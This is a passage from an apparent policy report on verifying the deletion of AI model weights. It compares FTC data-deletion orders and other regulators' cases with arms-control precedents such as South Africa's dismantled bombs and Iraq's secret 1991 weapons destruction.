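The FTC's order against Everalbum sets out the form of the sworn statement, which must include the date and the signatory's name and title. The signatory need not have taken part in the deletion, and the statement need not list the copies or explain how the company found them. A compliance report due after a year must describe in more detail how the company complied. Everalbum, which continued as Paravision, confirmed the deletion in its compliance report. The FTC therefore relied on the company's own account, although it had accused the company of misleading customers about deletion.

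The Everalbum order's rule for material kept because of a lawsuit or another legal duty would be worth copying in any agreement on weights. The company has to describe the material in detail and identify the duty, then delete the material within 30 days of the duty ending and swear to that deletion as well. This means that a copy under legal hold is declared and someone is responsible for it.

The most recent example, the FTC's March 2026 settlement with OkCupid, provided even less assurance of deletion. In 2014 the dating site gave user photos to Clarifai, a facial-recognition company whose investors included some OkCupid executives. Riverfront Times' *Your 2014 OkCupid Profile Might Be Powering Facial Recognition Tech* points out that the settlement didn't require Clarifai to delete anything. Clarifai hadn't been accused of wrongdoing.

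Clarifai nevertheless certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the data, which included 3 million photos, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). Nine days later it told the office of Lori Trahan, a member of Congress, that it had also deleted any models trained on them. It did not answer when Reuters asked how many models there were and how long they had been in use.

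The certificate that Reuters saw concerned the data, while the claim about the models comes from what Trahan's office said it had been told. Clarifai also said it had not shared the data with third parties, but customers may still have received models trained on it. Over twelve years, Clarifai could have sold software, adapted it and made backups. It may well have deleted everything it could find, but the public has no way to tell.

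Ordinary carelessness is another reason to doubt an unsupported statement. The FTC's complaint against Amazon alleges that the company repeatedly discovered over several years that it was failing to delete location data when customers asked, and that it failed to fix the problem each time.

### What other regulators have done

A case that predates the first model deletion orders is a better test of on-site checks. Google's Street View cars had recorded fragments of people's internet traffic from unsecured wireless networks while photographing streets. In May 2010 the Irish regulator asked Google to delete the Irish data, and Google did so while an independent third party watched. In November Google promised the British regulator, the ICO, that it would delete the British data too. ICO auditors visited Google's London office the following summer to review the company's privacy procedures.

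In July 2012 Google told the ICO that it still had some of the British data, and apologised. Its list of disks had been incomplete, and neither a written promise nor an audit of procedures had exposed the gap. Google found the data by physically inspecting and rescanning thousands of disks from the cars, a slow search that it had to do itself. In June 2013 the ICO issued a formal notice giving Google 35 days to destroy what remained.

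France has tried putting the burden of proof on the company. In October 2022 its data-protection authority, the CNIL, fined Clearview AI, an American face-recognition company, €20 million and ordered it to delete the data of people in France within two months, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day after that. Clearview sent no proof that it had complied, so in 2023 the CNIL imposed another €5.2 million, without having to find a surviving photo on an American server. This approach penalizes a company that doesn't reply, but it doesn't help the regulator judge proof from one that does, and it works poorly against a company with no assets in the country to seize.

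In January 2025, South Korea's privacy commission ordered the destruction of a scoring model that Alipay had built with data on Kakao Pay's users.

Private lawsuits can also lead to deletion, though not always of the model. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued Anthropic over millions of pirated books it had downloaded. The judge ruled in June 2025 that training on books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion and to destroy the files it had downloaded from two pirate libraries, along with copies made from them. The settlement did not require Anthropic to delete its models. Losing a training set harms a developer far less than losing the model trained on it, so Anthropic has comparatively little reason to cheat.

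### Whether deletion is too harsh

Wilf-Townsend objects that the orders follow a "no bad bytes" rule, which requires deleting the whole model if any of its training data was unlawful, however little that data contributed. He thinks the FTC's own cases were plausibly reasonable, because companies like Everalbum had built specialised tools largely from the data in question. He distinguishes these from general language models, where a single source may be a tiny share of the training data. He estimates that Shakespeare's complete works come to about 1.2 million tokens and cites a report that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, so Shakespeare would make up about one part in 11 million. Under the orders' existing wording, one unlawfully used 500-word blog post could require deletion of the whole model.

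He worries partly that anyone with a small claim could threaten a developer's main asset and demand a payment unrelated to the harm. *The New York Times* has already asked a court to order OpenAI to destroy its models that incorporate the newspaper's articles. No court had ruled on model deletion when he wrote, and the FTC had never had to defend its authority because the companies hadn't challenged it.

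He proposes that a judge first estimate how much of the model's value came from the unlawful data. If most of it did, deletion is probably fair. If not, the judge should consider whether the company knew what it was doing, how the harm of keeping the model compares with the harm of destroying it, and whether a milder remedy, such as filtering the model's outputs, would work. He compares an innocent developer to a landowner who mistakenly builds slightly over a neighbour's boundary. If the intrusion is small and removal would be expensive, courts usually let the building stand and make its owner pay the neighbour for the land.

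Supporters of deletion reply that fines leave the model in use. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, complained in 2019 that a fine against YouTube would not remove the value its prediction algorithm had gained from children's data. A model can also retain the data it was trained on, and Google researchers got ChatGPT to reproduce more than 10,000 passages from its training data word for word. Margot Kaminski, a law professor who reviewed Wilf-Townsend's article for Jotwell in 2025, objects that his test would ask courts to value each part of the training data. She argues that one advantage of deletion is that nobody has to put a price on a privacy violation, and that the test would bring that problem back.

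Kaminski is right that the valuation would be difficult, but Wilf-Townsend needs only a rough answer, which is easy to reach in the Shakespeare example. The hard cases are in between, such as a general model fine-tuned on a small but valuable set of unlawful data.

The law professor Christina Lee argues that the FTC uses two different remedies under one name. One takes away the profits from unlawful data. The other, like a product recall, removes a model because using it harms people, whether or not anyone broke the law in making it. Lee doubts that either remedy usually suits AI, because deleting a widely used model may hurt innocent companies that built on it while barely affecting the wrongdoer. But she accepts that a recall might be justified if the potential harm is great enough.

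A treaty to delete a dangerous model would be a recall in this sense. The share of unlawful training data would be irrelevant, so Wilf-Townsend's main objection wouldn't apply. The objection still matters for verification, because the more a model is worth compared with the penalty for lying, the less a sworn statement can be trusted. Everalbum could presumably train another face-recognition model with users' consent, but an order that would put a company out of business gives its managers a much stronger reason to keep a copy.

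US support for the remedy may be fading. FTC commissioner Mark Meador said on the day of the OkCupid settlement that such deletions "are viewed as the more extreme measures", according to Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*, though he added that all options remained available. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Designing Technology Remedies* (2026), published two months later, still recommends data deletion and disgorgement (giving up the gains) where a company obtained data unlawfully.

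### Why an oath works better on a company than on a state

A sworn statement adds little to what a verifier can observe, but it increases what a liar stands to lose. Suppose keeping a forbidden model is worth *G* to a company, exposure would cost it *L*, and the chance of exposure is *q*. Keeping the model is profitable on average only if *G* is greater than *q* × *L*. If a secret copy would save $2 million in retraining, and exposure would cost $20 million in penalties, legal fees and lost customers, the expected loss exceeds the saving whenever the chance of exposure is above 10%. The person who signs also risks prison but gets only a small part of the gain.

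For a company, *q* may well be that high. The company has to use the model to earn money from it, so engineers, customers and suppliers may notice. Employees can leave, as Wylie did, and find work elsewhere. A lawsuit, bankruptcy or takeover can expose the company's files to outsiders years later, and a 20-year order leaves plenty of time for one of these. The regulator doesn't have to find the copy itself. In the Cambridge Analytica case, a former employee and journalists did so, although Facebook had by then held the certificates for up to two years.

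By the same reasoning, the threat of exposure is a weak deterrent when losing the model would ruin the company. If *G* is $10 billion and *L* is $5 billion, cheating pays even when exposure is certain. A regulator would then have to inspect the company directly or rely on the people who sign and carry out the order to fear being punished personally.

Nearly every part of the calculation changes when a state holds the weights. An official who signs a false declaration on the government's instructions need not fear prosecution by that government, and may risk serious punishment by refusing. A whistleblower risks punishment like Vanunu's. No outside court can order a government to open its files, and the government can benefit from the model without selling anything, by keeping the weights unused as insurance. If the government believes that its security depends on the weights, *G* may exceed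 any sanctions that other states would be willing to impose.

Between states, the two sides also dispute who has to prove what, as Iraq and its weapons inspectors did. The FTC can require a company to produce records and punish it for refusing, but a state checking a rival's deletion has to negotiate for that power beforehand and has no police to enforce it afterwards.

A treaty could still require each government to order its own developers to delete models, backed by sworn statements, whistleblower protection and a public body that inspects machines. With these measures, an honest government would probably find copies that its companies had forgotten or hidden. But rival governments would learn the result from that government's declaration and would have to decide whether to believe it.

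## How the destruction of physical weapons is witnessed and counted

When states give up weapons under a treaty, they usually let foreign inspectors count the weapons and watch the destruction. Over several decades, arms-control negotiators have developed a fairly standard procedure:

1. The owner declares how many weapons it has, of which types, and where.
2. Inspectors visit the declared sites and count the weapons, which gives a baseline for later counts.
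3. They tag each weapon with a unique number and put seals on containers, so that nobody can swap the contents unnoticed.
4. They authenticate each item, which means confirming that it is a real weapon of the declared type and not a dummy.
5. The owner destroys the weapon in front of them, for example by cutting, crushing or burning it.
6. The inspectors examine the remnants to make sure that nobody could put the weapon back together.
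7. They keep returning, often for years, to check that the owner has not kept or made any more.

Few treaties have used all seven steps. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles after exchanging lists and counting each other's stocks. Inspectors watched the gates of one missile plant in each country until 2001. Under the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, the parties scrapped or converted some 50,000 tanks, guns, aircraft and other items, subject to inspection. The START treaty of 1991 required owners to put unique numbers on mobile missiles and to leave cut-up bombers in the open, where the other side's satellites could see them. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, inspectors stayed at the destruction plants while they ran, and by July 2023 the owners had destroyed all 72,000 tonnes they had declared. New START, signed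 in 2010, gave a number to every long-range missile and heavy bomber.

Steps 2 to 6 cover only what the owner has declared. Syria's declared chemical weapons had been destroyed by January 2016, but international investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped sarin, a nerve agent, in March 2017.

### Checking a warhead without learning its design

Authentication is hardest for nuclear warheads. The owner could hand over dummies and keep the real ones, and inspectors can't check by opening or X-raying a warhead because the owner keeps its design secret. New START and its predecessors largely avoided the problem by counting missiles and bombers, which are large and easy to identify.

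One way to check the warhead itself is to agree on a few attributes, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, and build a machine that measures them but shows only a green or red light. Each side then has to make sure that the other hasn't tampered with the machine. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, point out that the owner also knows exactly what a fake has to do to pass. They propose comparing each warhead with a reference warhead known to be genuine, an idea they developed further in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). The comparison is designed as a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else.

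They explain the idea with marbles. Alice wants to show Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number:

1. Alice prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same secret, random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair.
2. Bob picks nine pairs and counts them to check that they match.
3. Alice empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair.
4. Bob counts the marbles in both buckets.

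If each bag holds 37 marbles and the last two buckets already held 512 each, Bob counts 549 in each bucket. He knows that the bags match, but he can't work out how many marbles they hold because he never saw the 512. If the bags were different, Alice would need one mismatched pair of buckets to hide the difference, and Bob would leave that pair until last only one time in ten.

In a warhead inspection, a neutron beam is aimed at the object, and detectors count the neutrons that pass through. The owner secretly preloads each detector with a count equal to the number of neutrons a genuine warhead would block, so a genuine warhead brings every detector to the same total. The inspector then sees an image that is blank apart from random noise, whereas a fake produces visible features.

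In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) built a small version with stacks of aluminium and steel cubes in place of warheads. Their detectors contain droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them, so they have no electronics to tamper with. The team set the target at about 1,200 bubbles per detector and could tell rearranged stacks from the original.

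In this method, the inspector randomly assigns a set of preloaded detectors to each item. Suppose the owner presents a genuine reference warhead and nine fakes, and prepares nine of the ten sets to match the fakes. The set prepared for the genuine warhead has a 10% chance of being assigned to it, in which case all ten items appear genuine. Otherwise there is a mismatch, and if the test misses mismatches 10% of the time, the owner's total chance of escaping detection is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%. A second independent round would reduce it to under 4%.

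Fast neutrons alone can't distinguish plutonium from some well-chosen substitutes. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian, 2017) describes a test that used high-energy photons instead, because each isotope absorbs them at specific energies. The test distinguished depleted uranium from a lead sheet that matched its mass per unit area to within 1%. With this technique the inspector sees a scrambled measurement instead of a blank image, so it is less certain that the inspection reveals nothing about the weapon's design.

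Neither team tested a real warhead, and both methods require a reference warhead known to be genuine. Vavrek and colleagues suggest that inspectors could get one by arriving unannounced at a random launch site and taking a warhead from a missile on active duty, but they consider how to establish a reference an open problem.

### Showing that the erased file was the model

As with proofs of retention, the verifier of a deletion has to know that the file was the real model, not an early checkpoint or a deliberately weakened version. The verifier could choose, without warning, a machine that is serving customers and copy the reference from it, which would be the equivalent of taking a warhead from an active missile. The verifier could also check the file against an earlier hash commitment and compare its answers with those customers receive.

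Authenticating model weights should be easier than authenticating a warhead. Genuine copies of a file are identical bit for bit, whereas two warheads of the same type differ slightly, and a verifier can test a model by using it. But authentication achieves less for weights, because destroying a genuine warhead shrinks an arsenal, while an owner that deletes a genuine copy of the weights still has the model if it kept another copy.

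### South Africa's six bombs

South Africa destroyed its nuclear weapons before telling anyone it had them, so inspectors had to reconstruct what had happened. By November 1989 it had completed six simple atomic bombs, one of them suitable only for an underground test, and had made the uranium core for a seventh. NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types* estimates that each bomb contained 50 to 60 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which has a much larger share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the explosion, than natural uranium does.

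In February 1990, President F. W. de Klerk ordered South Africa's nuclear bombs dismantled. By September 1991, staff had removed the uranium, melted it down and returned it to the state's Atomic Energy Corporation. South Africa had meanwhile joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in October it gave a list of its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert such material to weapons. The list included hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium, but South Africa didn't say the uranium had come from bombs and wasn't required to.

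IAEA inspectors therefore spent more than a year checking the uranium before they officially knew about the weapons. During this time they asked to see Vastrap, an air force range in the Kalahari desert. There they found a metal shed with a concrete ramp on the floor, which their hosts said was for storage and repairs. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) correctly reports no evidence of nuclear testing at the site, but it doesn't mention the two shafts South Africa had dug there for nuclear tests in the 1970s. Stumpf (1995), who had chaired the dismantling committee, said that workers had put up a shed over one of the shafts in 1987.

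De Klerk announced the former programme on 24 March 1993, one day after staff had finished destroying documents about it. The inspectors could no longer watch the dismantling, but they could ask how much uranium-235 the country had ever produced. An enrichment plant separates natural uranium into a small enriched product and a large depleted remainder. It doesn't create or destroy uranium-235, so the material balance should be:

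uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the enriched product + uranium-235 in the depleted remainder + losses

If more went in than the owner could account for, the difference might be in a hidden bomb.

The calculation was difficult because the depleted uranium was in more than 270 cylinders, which Stumpf says contained far more uranium-235 in total than the bomb material did. Nobody had measured the depleted uranium accurately because it was worth little. If the cylinders held 2,000 kilograms of uranium-235, for example, a measurement error of 2.5% would amount to 50 kilograms, roughly enough for one bomb.

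The team's first balance showed a discrepancy. The team then went through thousands of operating records, compared them with the plant's electricity use since 1980, and estimated how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have made. By the time of the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), the discrepancy had shrunk enough for the agency to call it "reasonable to conclude" that the declared amount was consistent with what the plant could have produced. VERTIC (2021), a treaty verification organisation, calls this the only practical attempt to verify how much bomb material an enrichment programme had made outside international safeguards.

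Besides checking the uranium, the inspectors compared the bombs' construction logs with the lists of dismantled parts and found that the serial numbers on surviving components matched the records. They visited sites that South Africa had listed and others they chose themselves. In July 1993 they watched workers fill the test shafts with sand and plugs of reinforced concrete.

### Why the account was believed, and what stayed uncertain

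Much of the evidence came from records that plant staff had made for their own purposes, some as far back as the mid-1970s. International rules required South Africa to keep such records for only five years, so the inspectors were lucky that the records survived. Forging them later would have meant making years of electricity, feed and production figures agree with one another. South Africa also offered access "anywhere, any time, any place - within reason", according to Stumpf.

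South Africa's government had little reason to cheat. The war in Angola had ended, apartheid was about to end, and the country's leaders wanted a clear record before they lost power. Nelson Mandela's government, which took over in 1994, had good reason to expose any bomb its predecessors had hidden, and none has been found.

Some gaps remained. South Africa had no records of the dismantling of its test device, or of how much natural and depleted uranium the programme had used. It also refused to identify its foreign suppliers, so inspectors couldn't compare its import figures with the sellers' records. An independent auditor, a retired physics professor, followed the dismantling, but *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (Kelley, 2020) says the auditor largely limited himself to the uranium. Kelley, the only IAEA employee cleared to examine the bomb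 designs, describes the destruction of the other parts as haphazard. Staff damaged the gun barrels beyond reuse but put other parts in storage.

Kelley nevertheless thinks South Africa's declaration was correct. He and Stumpf both took part in the process, so neither is a neutral judge of it. The IAEA returned to the main sites in 2004 but did not formally conclude until 2010 that all of the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use. By then it had lost most of its records of the 1993 visits. Some turned up in 2008, but a file clerk destroyed them the following year.

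The inspectors' definition of destruction would also be useful for weights. One of their criteria is that putting the item back together would be no quicker or cheaper than building a new one. Encrypted weights without a key would meet this criterion for as long as breaking the cipher cost more than training again. The day-80 checkpoint in the earlier example would fail it, because finishing the training run would be far cheaper than starting again.

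### Weapons and weights compared

| Property | Nuclear weapons | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Countable | Each is a separate object that can carry a serial number | The number of copies can change within minutes |
| Bulky | Each South African bomb needed at least 50 kg of enriched uranium | A terabyte fits on a portable drive |
| Slow to make | South Africa made six in about ten years | The first copy takes months of training, and each further one takes minutes |
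| Leave remnants | Inspectors can weigh the uranium and examine the parts | An erased drive, or a shredded one, doesn't show what it used to hold |
| Consume traceable material | Every bomb needs uranium or plutonium from a large plant | Training uses many chips and much electricity, but copying uses almost none |
| Copyable | A second bomb needs as much uranium as the first | A copy is perfect and leaves the original unchanged |

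South Africa's account was credible mainly because inspectors could check it against the country's uranium. A hidden bomb would have left about 50 kilograms missing from the material balance, so they didn't have to search the whole country. Inspectors couldn't find a hidden copy of a model this way, because copying a model leaves no such gap.

Verifiers could draw up something like a material balance for training. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that chips are easier to control than data or algorithms because they are physical objects. If inspectors knew how many chips a country had and what each had been used for, they could estimate whether it had enough unexplained computing time to train an undeclared model. The ten methods in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) are also meant to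 find unauthorised training runs and data centres. A material balance would put an upper limit on how many different models a country could have made, but not on how many copies of each it had kept.

### The Guardian's drives

In 2013 the British newspaper *The Guardian* held secret files that Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, had taken from the US National Security Agency. Many of the files concerned GCHQ, the agency's British counterpart. The British government threatened legal action unless the paper returned or destroyed the files. On 20 July, *Guardian* staff used angle grinders and drills to destroy the computers and drives in the basement of their London office. Two GCHQ technicians watched and told them which components to destroy, including chips that controlled keyboards and trackpads.

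This was strong evidence that those particular devices had been erased, because the witnesses were experts who chose the method and could inspect the fragments. But other copies of the files were in the United States and Brazil, as the editor, Alan Rusbridger, had already told officials, and the paper continued to report on them from New York.

The government knew about the other copies, so nobody deceived it. It had argued that foreign spies might get the files from the newspaper's office, and destroying the drives removed that risk. But the technicians in the basement would have seen exactly the same thing if Rusbridger had kept quiet about the other copies. A verifier who watches a developer shred its drives can't tell from that whether other copies exist, and unlike Rusbridger, a developer hiding a copy has no reason to mention it.

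### Knowledge that survives destruction

Arguably, physical weapons don't disappear completely either, because the people who built them remember how. In South Africa, Kelley says, the staff who dismantled the bombs paid little or no attention to the computer programs, and an ammunition plant near Cape Town kept much of the necessary expertise. In 1993 one of the former bomb facilities was making magnets of a kind used in uranium centrifuges. Kelley raises the possibility that this helped the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan.

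This objection narrows the difference, but mainly for rebuilding. A state with experienced bomb designers still needs enriched uranium, just as a developer with the data and recipe for a deleted model still needs a large training run. Inspectors can watch for both enrichment and large training runs, although training is getting cheaper much faster than enrichment. A hidden copy of the weights is more like a hidden finished bomb, because it can be used without rebuilding anything.

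South Africa also kept the uranium, which narrows the difference further. With that uranium and its former weapons engineers, the country could have rebuilt its bombs much faster than it first built them. But inspectors know where the uranium is and can measure it again every year. A developer could put a copy of its weights in a guarded vault, but checking the vault would not show whether other copies exist elsewhere.

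Germs are a closer physical comparison to model weights, because anyone with one live sample and a laboratory can grow more. After smallpox was eradicated, governments agreed that only two laboratories would keep the virus. But in 2014, scientists clearing out a storeroom at a US government laboratory in Maryland found forgotten vials of it from the 1950s, and the virus in two of them was still alive. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has banned germ weapons since 1975, has never had an inspectorate to look for such samples.

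## Iraq's undocumented destruction of weapons in 1991

In the summer of 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed a large part of its banned weapons, with no inspectors present, and kept few records. Its claim turned out to be largely true, but UN inspectors spent years trying to confirm it and couldn't. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq, mainly on the grounds that it still had such weapons. South Africa had also destroyed weapons before telling anyone about them, but its records and its uranium supported its account. A developer that erased a model first and had to prove it afterwards would be in a position closer to Iraq's than to South Africa's.

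### A secret destruction and a late admission

After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 687 on 3 April 1991. It required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and every missile with a range above 150 kilometres. Iraq had 15 days to declare what it held, and international inspectors would then supervise the destruction. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was responsible for the nuclear programme, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), was responsible for the rest. The sanctions that had cut off most of Iraq's trade since its invasion of Kuwait would stay in place until it complied.

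Iraq declared 48 long-range missiles and concealed another 85, almost two thirds of what it had left. It declared 30 missile warheads designed for chemical weapons, concealed 45 more "special" warheads for chemical or biological weapons, and declared no biological weapons. According to UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), a working document by UNSCOM's successor, Iraqi officials later said they had kept the concealed weapons for about two months because they thought the country's existence was at stake. They said that in early July Hussein Kamel, President Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of the weapons industry, ordered the weapons destroyed. Crews blew up missiles and warheads and buried the pieces in the desert. They melted other equipment in foundries and threw some into rivers.

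Iraq admitted the destruction in March 1992, but only of its missiles and chemical weapons. Until July 1995, it denied having had a biological weapons programme. It told inspectors that it had destroyed the weapons to remove items that would "complicate matters and prolong the process with UNSCOM", and that it had not meant to mislead anyone. In November 1997, it wrote to the Security Council that the destruction had been "carried out entirely unrecorded" because nobody had foreseen a need to prove it. An UNSCOM briefing republished by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008) quotes the letter.

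Neither statement was quite right. Iraq had given UNSCOM an inventory of the destroyed missiles two years before the letter, so some records existed. According to another briefing, the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Iraq Missile-Related Issues* (2008), Iraq had also said that it destroyed equipment in secret partly to hide what it had bought and how far its missile programme had got. A government can sincerely want to get rid of a weapon and also want to hide that it existed. A developer that had trained a model in breach of a treaty might likewise erase both the weights and the training logs, destroying its best evidence that it had eventually complied.

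### How inspectors tried to check it afterwards

UNSCOM had powers that no AI inspectorate is likely to get. Tucker (1996), a former UNSCOM inspector, calls them the most intrusive in the history of international inspection in *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment*. Inspectors could visit any site in Iraq without notice, take documents and samples, interview staff and photograph the country from the air. Iraq often obstructed them, but it had no legal right to refuse. Tucker notes that no country would agree to such terms in a negotiation. The Security Council could impose them because Iraq had lost a war.

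The main method was a material balance, as in South Africa, but of whole weapons instead of uranium. The balance worked best for imported missiles. Iraq said it had bought 819, and UNSCOM's *Letter dated 27 January 1999* (1999), which contains its final report on disarmament, accounts for them as follows:

8 (early use) + 516 (war with Iran) + 69 (tests) + 93 (Gulf War) + 48 (destroyed under supervision) + 85 (destroyed secretly) = 819

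The supplier confirmed the deliveries and provided serial numbers for the engines. In 1996 and 1997 inspectors dug up the remains of the 85 secretly destroyed missiles and identified engines from 83 of them. UNSCOM's members said they were satisfied about 817 of the 819 missiles.

The inspection was strikingly successful, given that it began years after the event. Its success depended on having a total from outside Iraq and on engines tough enough to survive an explosion. The same inventory also listed seven missiles made in Iraq, so there was no foreign supplier to ask about them. Inspectors found no trace of them. Iraq said they had been for training, and later said it had secretly removed them from the debris.

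UNSCOM mostly could not verify the destruction of items that Iraq had melted down, because melting removed much of the evidence. Iraq said it had secretly destroyed 29,662 chemical and biological munitions, many of them empty. UNSCOM accepted the destruction of about 13,660 but could not account for 15,900 that Iraq said it had melted. To show that it had melted missile engine parts, Iraq presented 91 metal ingots weighing 89 tonnes, but only 24 contained visible signs of missile parts, and the foundries had been melting other scrap at the same time.

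Dated aerial photographs also helped to check the details of Iraq's story. Iraq produced a document to show that 15 special warheads had arrived at Nibai on 8 July 1991 and that crews had destroyed them the next day. A photograph from 9 July showed no warheads and no destruction there. Iraq also said it had destroyed some missile launchers at Bismayah in July, but changed the date to October after photographs contradicted this too. UNSCOM's own regular flights with an American U-2 aircraft began only in September 1991, so the July photographs presumably came from a government that had taken them for other reasons.

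Interviews did not fill the gaps, because Iraq had coached its witnesses. According to the first briefing, Iraq spent six years preparing staff to repeat the false date for the launchers. UNSCOM interviewed Iraqi officials hundreds of times about the biological programme, and their answers often contradicted Iraq's written declaration, even allowing for faulty memories.

Iraq also admitted that in 1992 it had planted pieces of ordinary warheads where it claimed to have destroyed special ones. When inspectors found pieces of special warheads at a site Iraq hadn't declared, it said that a farmer had dug them up a kilometre away and reburied them two metres deep. Six months later, it admitted that it had destroyed warheads at the undeclared site.

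### The balance for one bomb

The R-400, a bomb for aircraft, is a good test of the method because Iraq said that it had destroyed most of them in secret. Some R-400s carried biological agents. Others held the ingredients of sarin, and some were empty. Iraq said it had made 1,550. UNSCOM's detailed figures, which combine Iraq's declarations with what inspectors found, can be set out like this:

| What Iraq said about the bombs | Number | What UNSCOM found |
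|---|---|---|
| Left after the war, with sarin ingredients | 337 | All 337, a few of them apparently made for biological agents |
| Left after the war, empty | 58 | All 58 |
| Destroyed by bombing in the war | 160 | Remains consistent with the number |
| Destroyed secretly, with sarin ingredients | 527 | Remains consistent with the number, and documents |
| Destroyed secretly, with biological agents | 157 | Remains of up to 60, and documents that didn't mention the agents |
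| Melted secretly, empty | 308 | No evidence |
| **Total** | **1,547** | |

The columns differ by only three, 1,547 against 1,550. The secretly destroyed bombs total 992, although UNSCOM's summary gives "more than 1,000". At least 405 of them left nothing that inspectors could count: the 308 melted bombs and 97 of the biological ones. UNSCOM's summary says that about 500 were impossible to account for because of their condition, but it doesn't break that figure down.

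A larger problem is that the total of 1,550 also came from Iraq. If Iraq had made 1,650 bombs, hidden 100 and declared the rest, the table would still balance. UNSCOM warned that its balances often relied on totals it had not verified. A developer's declared inventory has the same weakness.

UNSCOM therefore looked for a part that Iraq couldn't easily have made in unlimited numbers. Each R-400 needed a tail section with a parachute, so a full count of tail sections would set a maximum for the number of bombs. Iraq supplied the figures, but inspectors had not finished checking them in the field when they left in December 1998. The limit might have been loose anyway, because UNMOVIC later judged that Iraq probably had suitable tails from ordinary bombs.

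Even the number of chemical weapons Iraq had used in the 1980s was uncertain. In July 1998 an inspector found an air force document indicating that Iraq had dropped about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs in that decade than it had declared. Iraqi officials took the document from her team before she could copy it. If the document was right, the starting figure for 1991 was thousands of bombs too low. Iraq eventually handed over the document and said that an officer had compiled it without the records of three airbases, which had been lost when the bases were overrun. UNMOVIC was still reviewing that explanation in March 2003.

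### Missing warheads and traces of VX

The physical evidence supported most of Iraq's count of destroyed missile warheads but undermined parts of its story. Inspectors found remains of 43 to 45 of the 45 special warheads that Iraq said it had destroyed. They found no remains of about 50 conventional warheads, roughly half of them imported and half made in Iraq. By June 1998 they had searched every site Iraq had named, so more digging there was unlikely to help.

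Iraq said that 20 of the special warheads had held only alcohol, one of two ingredients that mix to form a nerve agent. But laboratory tests on some of the fragments detected chemicals left behind when nerve agents, particularly VX, break down. Iraq had admitted making 3.9 tonnes of VX but denied ever putting it into weapons. International experts who met in October 1998 concluded that the results conflicted with Iraq's account. Experts also doubted Iraq's claim that it had destroyed 15 biological warheads all at once, and UNSCOM inferred that Iraq had kept some of them past July 1991.

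The discrepancy over whether the warheads had held VX or alcohol did not show that any still existed, because a warhead's former contents have no bearing on whether it was destroyed. But UNSCOM could hardly ignore the discrepancy, because it had to rely on the same officials for the number of warheads. Each false detail made the rest of the declaration less credible, including the parts that were true.

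### The documents of August 1995

Hussein Kamel fled to Jordan in August 1995. Iraq then led inspectors to his chicken farm, where they collected boxes of papers, photographs and videotapes on its weapons programmes, more than a million pages in all. Iraq blamed Kamel for hiding them. It also admitted for the first time that it had filled bombs and warheads with biological agents.

UNSCOM concluded that Iraq had "very substantially misled" it for four years, and it withdrew positive findings it had reported to the Security Council. Those findings had generally taken Iraq's declarations at face value. From then on, inspectors wanted documents or physical evidence for everything, and they re-examined the secret destruction of 1991 in detail.

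The new papers were far from complete. Only about 200 of the documents concerned biological weapons, and many of those were reprints from foreign scientific journals. UNSCOM believed that Iraq had handed over selected categories and withheld others.

Kamel told UN interviewers in Jordan that he had ordered the destruction of all the banned weapons and that none remained. The interview became public only in 2003. He was about as well placed to know as anyone and had just betrayed the government he was describing, but he had also run the deception for years. His word could not establish that the weapons were gone while so much of the physical evidence was missing.

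### Who had to prove what

In August 1998 Iraq demanded that UNSCOM either show that it still had banned weapons or declare that it had complied. UNSCOM replied that the Security Council had given Iraq the duty to disclose and the inspectors the duty to check. It argued that reversing those duties would make a serious error likely, because Iraq controlled access to the most important information.

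Iraq reasonably complained that it could not hand over weapons that no longer existed, or records if those were gone too. Seven years of inspections had not uncovered a hidden arsenal. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq*, a chronology of the inspections, reports that a UN panel concluded in March 1999 that "the bulk of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes has been eliminated", though the panel added that important questions remained.

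UNSCOM had a stronger answer to Iraq's claims about records than to its claims about weapons. Iraq had repeatedly denied the existence of documents that it later produced or inspectors later found. Its reassurances about particular weapons could also be wrong. For example, Iraq argued that 550 missing artillery shells no longer mattered because the mustard gas in them would have decayed. Inspectors tested similar shells in 1998 and found the mustard still 94% to 97% pure.

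It was fair to make Iraq produce the information, since only Iraq had it. But that rule doesn't settle what should happen when an owner has really destroyed both the weapon and the proof. Resolution 1284, which created UNMOVIC in 1999, was meant to help by requiring a precise definition of what Iraq still had to do. For the R-400 bomb, UNMOVIC asked Iraq to present any that remained and to provide more documents and credible evidence that production had stopped after September 1990. If Iraq had no bombs or documents left, it could have done little to meet these requests.

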